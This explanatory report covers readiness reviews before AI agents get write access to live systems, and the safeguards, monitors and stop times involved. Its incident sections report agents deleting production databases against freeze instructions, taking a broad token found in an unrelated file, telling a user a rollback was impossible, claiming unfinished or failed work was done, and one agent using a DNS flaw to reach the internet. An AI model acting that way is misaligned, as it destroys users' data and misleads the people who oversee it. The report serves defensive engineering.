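# Operational readiness reviews before AI agents get access to real-world tools

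## How readiness reviews work, and what an AI agent changes

An operational readiness review is a structured pre-launch check of whether a team can run a system safely and who will deal with its failures. Large operators of online services, including Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed the practice for ordinary software. It now has to cover the harder case of deciding whether a team may give an AI agent write access to a live system, such as the database that holds a company's customer orders.

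An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human input between steps. Its tool access is the set of permissions and connections that let it read or change things outside itself. A customer-service agent might have tools for looking up a booking, changing it and paying a refund. If it can pay refunds, its mistakes can move money as well as waste the customer's time with wrong answers.

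Most of the vocabulary of readiness reviews comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a practice named at Google. SRE teams run software services using engineering methods and explicit reliability targets. A target, called a service level objective (SLO), might be that 99.9% of requests succeed each quarter. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which a team can use for risky releases. After an incident, SRE teams write a postmortem that covers what happened, its causes and the follow-up work.

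Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an incident that involved ordinary automation and no AI. Google was retiring a single rack of cache machines. The software erased the rack's disks, as intended, but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again to find the fault. This time the list of machines to act on came back empty, and because of a bug the software treated the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Google's main data centers took over the traffic, so users saw only slightly slower service, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

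The blast radius of a system is the most damage that one failure or one set of credentials can do. Here a job that concerned one rack had a worldwide blast radius, and nobody had noticed. Google's engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the automation, and a similar incident three years later did far less damage. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the agreed safeguards are in place.

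### Google's production readiness review

Google's version of the check is the production readiness review (PRR), which an SRE team conducts before it takes responsibility for running a service. A PRR can come before or after launch. In the simple form described in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, the service has usually launched already, and its developers keep running it until it passes the review and the SRE team takes over. Google's later *SRE Engagement Model* places the PRR before general availability, the point at which a service accepts all users. A separate group of launch coordination engineers advises on launches.

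The review begins with an engagement phase. SRE leaders choose a team, and one to three of its engineers sit down with the developers to agree on an SLO, on any disruptive design changes the service may need and on a schedule for training. Then comes analysis. The reviewers study the design and the code, read the service's recent incidents and postmortems, and draw up a checklist specific to that service. Google gives examples of the items:

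- Do updates to the service affect an unreasonably large share of the system at once?
- Does the service report errors to central logging, including every exceptional condition that degrades a response or causes a failure for the user?
- Do monitoring and alerts cover all the request failures that users can see?

The reviewers turn the findings into a list of improvements, rank them by their importance for reliability and negotiate them with the developers. Both teams then make the improvements. This phase varies most in length because it depends on how mature the service is and how much engineering time is available. Next, the reviewers train the rest of the SRE team through design overviews, walkthroughs of a request's path and hands-on exercises. During onboarding, the SRE team gradually takes over operations, change management and access rights, while the developers stay available to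 help. The last phase, continuous improvement, has no end date. The SRE team reviews changes, responds to incidents, writes postmortems and adds what it learns to Google's internal guide to good practice.

Google reports that bringing in one service took two or three SREs and typically lasted two or three quarters. That is between four and nine engineer-quarters per service if those engineers did nothing else. Google generally keeps the ratio of SREs to developers below one to ten, so there were never enough reviewers. Teams waited months for a review to start, and many services never got one.

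Google responded by bringing SREs in during design, when a bad decision is still easy to reverse, and by building standard software frameworks that included logging, monitoring and load control. For a service built on such a framework, onboarding usually took one SRE one quarter, because there was much less to examine. Similarly, a company that routes every agent through the same controlled set of tools has less to review each time than one that lets each team connect its own tools.

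AWS's operational readiness review (ORR) is the other main model. *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022) describes how AWS turns lessons from its postmortems, called Corrections of Error, into checklist questions that each team answers for itself. Teams record their results and residual risk and put follow-up work in their own backlog, according to AWS's *The ORR tool*, and the questions cover only risks serious enough to block a general launch. Teams start the process at the design stage and, according to AWS's *Gaining adoption*, repeat it on the full service at least once a year.

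### What changes when the system is an agent

Much of this applies unchanged to an AI agent. Six national cyber security agencies from five countries argue in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations should manage AI systems inside their existing security frameworks, because these systems run on software, hardware and networks. An agent has an account, its actions leave logs, and its operators can restore an earlier version. But PRRs and ORRs also make assumptions about how software behaves, and several of these don't hold for agents.

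The most basic difference is that an agent's behavior is less repeatable. A reviewer of an ordinary service assumes that a test that passed yesterday will pass today if nobody has changed anything. That was never perfectly true of large distributed systems, but it was true often enough for reviewers to rely on test suites. An agent can take different actions in response to identical prompts, because the model's output involves chance and because the surrounding context and environment vary.

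Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' behavior varies when they repeat the same task. Six models attempted 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the order in which agents called their tools scored 0.87 and the arguments they passed scored 0.69. The differences in arguments were mostly harmless, such as a date in another format or a search phrased another way, but agents got the task right 90.2% of the time where the choice and order of tools were stable, against 61.2% where they were not. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old now, and the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

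The general finding holds for more recent models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of airline customer service. They scored consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, and averaged over tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Scores were low throughout, even though the researchers had switched off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could do a task often didn't succeed on every run, and for many of them just rewording the instruction changed the result.

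A reviewer can learn little from one successful demonstration. The SRE habit of thinking in rates still applies, since SLOs already allow for some failed requests. A reviewer can have the agent repeat each task many times and require a minimum score, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds before an agent moves from a pilot to production. But a rate only makes sense when the failures it counts are roughly equally serious. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine on average.

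An ordinary service may have broad permissions, but its code uses only a small part of them. If a billing program's account has permission to delete the customer table, a reviewer can read the code and confirm that it never does. An AI agent can take any action its permissions allow, so those permissions are the only firm description of what it might do. A reviewer therefore can't justify a broad grant by arguing that the agent won't need most of it, as they could for the billing program.

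Whose permissions the agent uses also matters, because agents commonly act with access lent by a person or another service. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider without administrator rights tells it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider, who has few rights, has gotten a trusted program with many rights to act for them, a pattern security engineers call a confused deputy. The audit trail then shows a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do, which delays detection.

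Identity controls still work against this, but only if the agent has its own identity. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, describes how the company runs agents in production. It rules out agents that operate on their developers' standing credentials, because one errant prompt could bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Google's agents must have identities distinct from those of human users, and they get access only on demand, with the permissions the task requires. The underlying rule, least privilege, long predates agents. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a system checking permissions only at startup may keep honoring an approval that no longer fits what the agent is doing.

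In an ordinary review, reviewers also assume that a program's instructions are in its code, which somebody has inspected, and that anything the program receives later is data. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so an attacker can plant instructions in something the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a phishing email might cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. Web pages and tool responses can also carry such instructions.

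Filters help, but the Australian Signals Directorate describes input controls as only a partial mitigation. A cautious reviewer will assume that some prompt injection eventually succeeds and will look at what a hijacked agent could reach. SRE teams already know how to assess this blast radius. Logs remain useful only if the agent has no write access to them, a restriction the Directorate's guidance also recommends.

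The PRR checklist items about errors and alerts rely on failures producing a signal, but agents often fail without one. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) defines a silent failure as an action that takes effect at the wrong target and raises no error. Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone adds a line near the top before the agent makes the edit. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In a test with 640 edits to real Python files, a shift of one line caused edits addressed by line number to silently corrupt 99.1% of the files. Edits that had to quote the existing text exactly never landed in the wrong place, but only 17.6% went through once the file had changed in layout or position. The rest returned an error, which at least lets an agent try again.

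Tools can also mislead in other ways. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return a success code with content that does not answer the request. For writes, its remedy is to read the value back. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes actions that take effect even though the tool reports an error or a timeout, so an agent that simply retries will repeat the action. A tool may also work perfectly while the action breaks a company rule that the tool does not enforce. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports many failures of this type in an airline test, with no tool error. Fixed checks just before each action raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%, though most tasks still failed.

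An agent's own account of its work can't replace an independent signal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers with what the database showed in 9,876 customer-service runs across eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent saying it had done the job, which is about one in sixteen of all runs. The share among failures was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checking helps a great deal, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani does not treat the cause as settled.

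Having another language model read the transcript did not solve the problem. None of the five models Advani tried as judges scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, largely because they took confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete. Logs of what an agent said, or of which calls returned "success", are therefore weak evidence. Recording the state of the database before and after the agent acts provides much stronger evidence and can be done with ordinary engineering.

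Finally, the model itself may change without the team knowing. Reviews of ordinary software assume that the team knows when its system changes, because the team makes the changes. A software library stays the same once the team pins it to one version, but a supplier can alter a model it hosts without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what can change this way: the model's weights, the instructions placed ahead of the user's text, the safety filters, or the routing that decides which model answers. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine suppliers' public documentation and programming interfaces. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a fixed snapshot that a customer can pin, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot a general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat"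 while the model behind it moved through several versions.

Pinning a snapshot helps, but Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Snapshots are also temporary. *AI Assurance* (2026) says suppliers usually retire a hosted model after twelve to eighteen months, and recommends that teams treat a change of model as a new release, with fresh testing. The rules of change management therefore still apply, provided the team treats a supplier's change as a change to its own system and has some way of noticing it.

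Rollback, the standard remedy when a release goes wrong, is less effective for AI agents. A team can restore an agent's earlier instructions, and its earlier model if the supplier still serves it, but neither step recalls an email or a payment the agent has already sent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes can spread further and faster than a human operator's. At Google, they therefore put more of the protection before the action. Any system that agents may change must offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. Human operators also have a "Red Button" that halts all agent actions in progress.

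Engineers who accept all of this can still disagree about whether a review should be able to block a launch or only advise on it. Some argue that no agent should get write access until reviewers outside the launching team are satisfied, because a team under pressure to ship will find reasons to ignore its own warnings. Others argue that the decision should stay with the team that knows the system, because approvals are slow, soon go out of date, and protect less well than limits built into the tools.

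## What went wrong when agents had real access

Both sides of that argument depend on assumptions about how agents fail in practice. Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 left enough public evidence to test those assumptions. None of the accounts mentions an attacker, but the evidence is uneven. Two accounts come mainly from customers who had just lost their data, and the third comes from a newspaper's anonymous sources and a company's denial.

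### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. The app was a demo, but it held real data, which SaaStr says covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

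Lemkin had declared a freeze and expected the agent to change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show each proposed change first. SaaStr says the agent got eleven warnings in capital letters. These were all written instructions to the model. Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze, and the agent could write directly to the app's database. Lemkin also had not realized that Replit used a single database for preview, testing and the live app at the time.

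Around July 18, the agent's database queries came back empty. It then ran "npm run db:push", which in such projects usually changes the database to match the structure defined in the code, and the live records disappeared. Most of this account comes from screenshots of the agent's own explanation, in which it wrote that it had "panicked". The agent generated this explanation afterward, in answer to a question, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The Stack noted in a skeptical report that Lemkin never published the full prompts, and it called "production" a rather grand term for a pet project.

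The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, according to his July 19 post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's introductory documentation already explained that a rollback covers database changes, but the agent had no access to it. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim. According to heise online, he lost around 100 hours of work.

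Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began giving apps separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps using the development database after a user publishes an app, while the public app uses another. With that separation, the same command would have wiped only test data. The freeze was harder to fix. On July 20 Lemkin complained publicly that Replit had no way to enforce one, and reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. Replit promised a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code, though SaaStr doubts that this amounts to a true freeze.

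### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes what four people told the Financial Times in February 2026 about Kiro, AWS's own coding agent. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running resources that made up the system, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The reports don't specify the task. A senior employee said only that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

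The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required for such a change.

Amazon disputes both the cause and the scale. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of AWS permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The company calls the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization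 before acting unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon also calls the interruption brief, but its statement doesn't include a duration to compare with the reported 13 hours.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted an environment. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, the role's permissions made it possible and the agent chose to do it, so the dispute over blame is partly about who is responsible for an agent's permissions. Amazon is surely correct that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, but nothing published so far settles whether an engineer would have chosen to.

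The Financial Times reported a second incident involving another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which would not rule out an effect on an internal service.

No public source describes how AWS restored Cost Explorer. The company wrote an internal postmortem, but The Stack notes that AWS publishes only about one full postmortem a year. Amazon said it now requires peer review for access to production (live) systems, but it did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. It added more human oversight in March 2026, after outages on its retail site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links those outages to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took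 from an old wiki.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database about 30 hours afterward in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

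The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single delete command, and the production database was gone within nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

Retellings of the incident disagree about which credential this was, but the two first-hand accounts are consistent. Crane says he created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom web domains. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway offers, and covered everything in the account. The token could therefore delete production storage, and Crane says he would never have stored it had he known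 that.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, but admits that the token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits apply to where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that could only change domains. A project token for the live app might still have been able to delete the app's volume.

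Several things might have stopped the deletion. The agent had written rules, and Crane presents its later "confession" as proof that it broke them. But the system rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a code repository. Its purpose was clear enough, but its wording didn't cover deleting a storage volume. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent called an older API endpoint that erased the volume immediately without asking for confirmation. Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, first responded that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evaluations for it. Railway does test its own dashboard assistant continuously, according to Abdelwahab, but this was a customer's agent calling the API directly.

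Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and after the deletion Railway's interface showed none. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Cooper's team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, yet more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The published accounts don't explain the delay.

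Railway has since changed the API so that all deletions, including those of backups, wait 48 hours.

### Two attempts to count

Three well-known stories can't show which failures are typical. Two collections from 2026 cast a wider net.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered public reports from 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, press coverage and court records. Merging 115 duplicates among the 602 candidates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a working source and a verbatim quotation supporting it. One curator assigned or settled the labels and a second person checked them all, but the second person could see the original labels, so the registry has no measure of how often two people would agree independently. The researchers disclose that their employer sells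 agent-security products.

The registry's most useful feature is a distinction between realized harm and demonstrated capability. Harm counts as realized only if a real party suffered a real consequence. Replit's deletion qualifies. A 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data does not, because nobody documented a customer who lost anything. The route by which an event became public predicts almost perfectly which label it gets:

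| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

The full catalog includes self-driving vehicles, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on a model's output. The relevant group here is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. That share mostly reflects how much security researchers publish, so it does not estimate the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody. Leaving out one research website, which supplied 75 of the 336 records, raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

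The same problem means the registry can't show whether agents cause less harm when they need approval before acting, which would be its most important finding for anyone deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Realized harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those for approval-gated agents. But almost all the approval-gated records come from researchers and responsible disclosures, which rarely involve realized harm whatever the agent's autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalog the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 45% and 41%. The main group has just two approval-gated records from real failures or attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

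Of the 81 realized harms, 34 involved no attacker, which matters for readiness reviews because security tests for agents often leave such cases out. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely cited test set, depend on prompt injection through a tool's response. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database while trying to fix a login problem.

The second collection is narrower but more detailed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, and most of the rest came from social media and product forums. The researchers worked through 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They classed 158 reports as incidents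 with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a working attack. The remaining 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated impact, so the analysis of impact covers only the other 207.

Among those 207, the most common harmful operation was writing, at 44%, such as replacing source files with placeholders or cutting them to zero bytes. Deletions made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys made up 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended outside the project the agent was working on. One agent, trying to delete a file named "~", deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for the home directory.

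In 68% of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it made false statements about what had happened, such as reporting invented test results. Among reports that mentioned recovery, 40% described total or partial permanent loss, and another 29% described a recovery that took the user substantial effort.

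Zhong and colleagues argue that agents miss damage partly because commands return some text without showing which files changed. They built a file system, YoloFS, that shows an agent what each command did and holds the changes until a user approves them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the job, but the changes still waited for the user's approval. The researchers tested their own system on a small number of tasks, but the result suggests that agents miss some damage because of their tools, and that changing the tools could fix this.

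### What public reports can't measure

Public collections of incidents can't establish a failure rate, because they include an unknown fraction of the failures and no data on the number of attempts. Suppose people ran 100 million coding-agent sessions during the period that Zhong and colleagues covered. If one harmful session in 100 led to a public report, their 158 confirmed incidents would imply about 15,800 harmful sessions, or one in 6,300. If only one in 10,000 did, the rate would be one harmful session in 63. Only the companies that run these services could have the figures to choose between those estimates, and neither collection estimates a failure rate.

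Publicly known incidents are also a skewed sample. Replit and PocketOS became famous because their customers wrote about them to large social media audiences. The Kiro incident became public because employees talked to a reporter. A large company that quietly restores its data has little reason to publicize the incident, and successful safeguards seldom make news. Tools with many users and open issue trackers collect more complaints, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub Copilot in Zhong and colleagues' sample are weak evidence of which is safer.

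Selection distorts percentages within the collections too. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the file reports where their awareness was known, but a user who never notices harm can't report it. Security researchers supplied the few cases in which the victim stayed unaware. The 68% figure for agents that carried on regardless may be too high, because users have little to complain about when an agent catches and reverses its own mistake. Advani's customer-service tests are better evidence on that point because the number of runs was known.

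The most frustrating gap for a reviewer is that the registry lists the tool access an agent held as unknown for all 487 records. It therefore can't show whether agents with narrower access do less damage, though this is plausible. For 390 of the records, the sources also contain no information on whether any safeguard worked or failed. These collections are useful for designing tests because they are good evidence that a failure can happen and of how it happens, but they can't show how often it happens or which control would have prevented it.

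### Conditions that recur across the cases

In all three incidents, the agent could do more than the people responsible for it believed. Lemkin didn't know that the test database was also the live one. Amazon says a role had broader permissions than expected. Crane thought the token he had stored was for managing domains. If asked beforehand what the agent could do, the owners would have given a confident but incorrect answer.

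At Replit and PocketOS, the limits people relied on were partly or wholly instructions to the model. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38, the agent ignored the instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context (the text the model can see) when the software condensed a long session that was running out of room. Some reports involved both. The models behind the Replit and PocketOS incidents are no longer the newest, and better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they still can't follow an instruction that is no longer in their context.

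Enforced safeguards often covered one way of taking an action but not another. Railway's 48-hour delay applied when a person clicked a button, but not when a program called the older endpoint. Likewise, in 77 of the file reports, an agent whose file tools blocked an action could do the same thing with a typed command. AWS reportedly had a two-person rule for such changes, but it did not apply when the engineers worked through an agent. These safeguards were built around how people normally work, and the agents worked differently, with no sign of trying to evade them.

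The agents also tended to take the destructive step while trying to fix a problem. By the available accounts, the Replit agent was responding to a database that appeared empty, Kiro was resolving an issue, and Cursor was dealing with mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked for a deletion in the Replit or PocketOS case, and no account suggests anyone did at AWS. A reviewer reading only the task description would therefore have had little warning of the worst thing the agent might do.

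Human approval was often missing or uninformed. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 file reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes by turning off prompts because a session could produce hundreds of them. In 31, the user could not reasonably have worked out from the prompt how the command would affect files. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this has the same weakness if an engineer can switch it off or approves without looking closely.

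The data at Replit and PocketOS was recoverable, but the people who needed it believed it was lost. An agent's false statement misled Lemkin, and a hosting provider's interface misled Crane. In both cases a copy survived the agent's commands, and somebody eventually restored it. The permanent losses that Zhong and colleagues recorded include personal files with no backup and work not yet saved to version control.

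## The case for reviews that can stop a launch

A team must pass a blocking review before it launches, whereas it may accept, postpone or reject the findings of an advisory review. Both kinds can use the same reviewers and checklist, so the power to block changes the outcome only when a team wants to launch despite a serious warning or would skip the review if it could.

The argument for letting reviews block a launch has three premises: the launching team gains from speed while other people bear the damage, some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, and an agent can act faster than a person can step in. Each is partly true, and the exceptions help show which launches need a review that can block them.

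### Who gains and who pays

A team that launches an agent gets the savings and the credit for shipping on time, but other people can suffer much of the damage. The car rental companies that depended on PocketOS had no say in whether a coding agent could reach PocketOS's storage. A launch can also harm other teams in the same company. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the company's launch reviewers had to make sure that a failed launch didn't take down other products.

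But Crane suffered from the PocketOS deletion too, and Lemkin lost his own work on Replit. Neither knowingly risked other people's data. They were wrong about the facts, and advice might well have been enough to correct them. A veto matters more when the team knows about the danger. If the AWS employee who called the Kiro outages "entirely foreseeable" was right, those outages are closer to that situation.

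The discussion of *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* on the forum LessWrong includes a better-known example. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers could advise against launching but had no veto, and the people deciding were under political pressure. The engineers' employer, the contractor Morton Thiokol, did at first recommend against the launch, but its managers reversed the recommendation after NASA officials objected. A veto does little to prevent an unsafe launch if the people who hold it depend on the people who want to launch.

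Reviewers have their own incentives. Google made launch review an SRE job, which gave reviewers a reason to put reliability ahead of other goals. Reviewers can expect blame for approving a bad launch but usually not for delaying a good one. Google saw the effect among its less experienced SREs, who were sometimes too cautious and averse to change. Giving reviewers the decision therefore replaces a bias toward launching with a bias toward delay, which is worthwhile only where a bad launch does much more harm than a late one.

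### Damage that nobody can reverse

Suppose a refund agent would save a company $5,000 a week, and a review that delays it by two weeks has a one-in-fifty chance of catching a serious fault. The delay costs $10,000. If the fault would have cost $200,000, the review saves $4,000 on average and isn't worth the delay. If it would have cost $5 million, the review saves $100,000 on average and is well worth it. These figures are invented, and the probability is very hard to estimate for a real agent. The worst possible loss is easier to estimate, because a reviewer can often work out an upper limit from the agent's permissions.

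That ceiling is lower when a team can easily reverse an agent's mistakes. A launch to a few users is then a good test in itself, and probably teaches the team more than reading a design document. Google releases almost all its updates this way, first to a few machines and then to more, and automatically rolls back a new version that causes problems. The method works badly when the first mistake could do serious, irreversible harm, such as leaking a customer list.

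Many actions are irreversible only because nobody has built a way to undo them. Railway built one for its API only after the PocketOS deletion. A company can therefore reduce the number of irreversible actions by changing its tools, but it can't make every action reversible. For example, it can't recall a message that an outsider has already read. Recovery also has to come in time. PocketOS got its data back, but a day too late for the customers collecting cars.

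### Acting before a person can react

No supervisor could have read the PocketOS agent's delete command, understood it and stopped it in nine seconds.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent used a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. It found the flaw while working on a training task that involved searching. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring software detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

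OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is almost four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, and it does not include the time someone needs to make the decision. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity.

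A person with a stop button can prevent most of the loss from a slower failure, such as an agent issuing wrong refunds all afternoon. So the premise about speed is strongest for single commands with large effects.

The premise also isn't a reason to prefer a blocking review over other protections. A spending cap or a delay on deletions works at any speed, and so does a monitor that stops a job automatically, as OpenAI's does when it detects that a research model has reached the internet. But these protections must exist before the agent starts work, because nobody can add them during those nine seconds, and somebody has to check that they do. That job, and the power to block the launch, should go to someone outside the launching team, because the team wants to launch quickly.

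### Google's launch reviewers

Google has run reviews of this kind on a large scale. In its early years, its engineering staff doubled every year, and new engineers risked repeating their predecessors' mistakes at launch. A small group of experienced engineers volunteered as consultants. They wrote checklists on topics such as when to consult the legal department and how to register a domain without misconfiguring it, and they reviewed many launches days or weeks beforehand.

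Within two years the requirements had become long and complicated. Google worried that negotiations between product developers and cautious SREs would slow launches down, so in 2004 the SRE organization set up a small full-time team, Launch Coordination Engineering. Its members acted as gatekeepers, signing off launches they judged safe, and were also responsible for making launches faster. The two roles are compatible because a developer who deals with one experienced reviewer and one known checklist can get an answer sooner than one who has to bargain with several wary teams.

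One of these engineers took 350 launches through the checklist in 3.5 years, or about two a week. The team averaged five people over that period, so Google estimates that it handled more than 1,500 launches in total. A new reviewer needed about six months of training. The checklist was a much lighter check than a PRR.

The sign-off seems to have allowed exceptions. When a team cut corners to launch sooner, the reviewers had to tell everyone with a stake in the launch what might fail and how likely that was. Google's account is good evidence that a handful of specialists can review hundreds of launches a year. It isn't good evidence of how much harm they averted, because it doesn't include the number of launches they refused or an estimate of the outages they prevented.

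As the volume grew, the team created a shorter review process for launches that were very unlikely to cause trouble. Google's example is a new feature that needs no new server programs and raises traffic by less than 10%. Such launches had an almost trivial checklist, and by 2008 they made up 30% of reviews.

Google admits that its efforts to limit the bureaucracy fell short, and that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service there "had become a legend". The criteria for the short path may be part of the explanation, though Google doesn't draw the connection. A new service normally needs a new server executable, so it would miss the example's conditions even if it had only ten users. Those conditions depend on novelty as well as possible damage, and a small new service is high in novelty but low in possible damage. An agent policy that sent every new agent to full review would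 repeat the problem.

Google eventually relied more on automation and shared infrastructure. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, reports that the company had up to 70 launches a week and that the checklist became a self-service tool. Several products also built frameworks for releasing a feature gradually, from a small share of users to all of them. Engineers hardened each framework so that most launches using it needed no launch reviewer. Similarly, reviewers could approve a payment tool once, with a fixed spending cap, and teams could then connect agents to it without a new decision each time.

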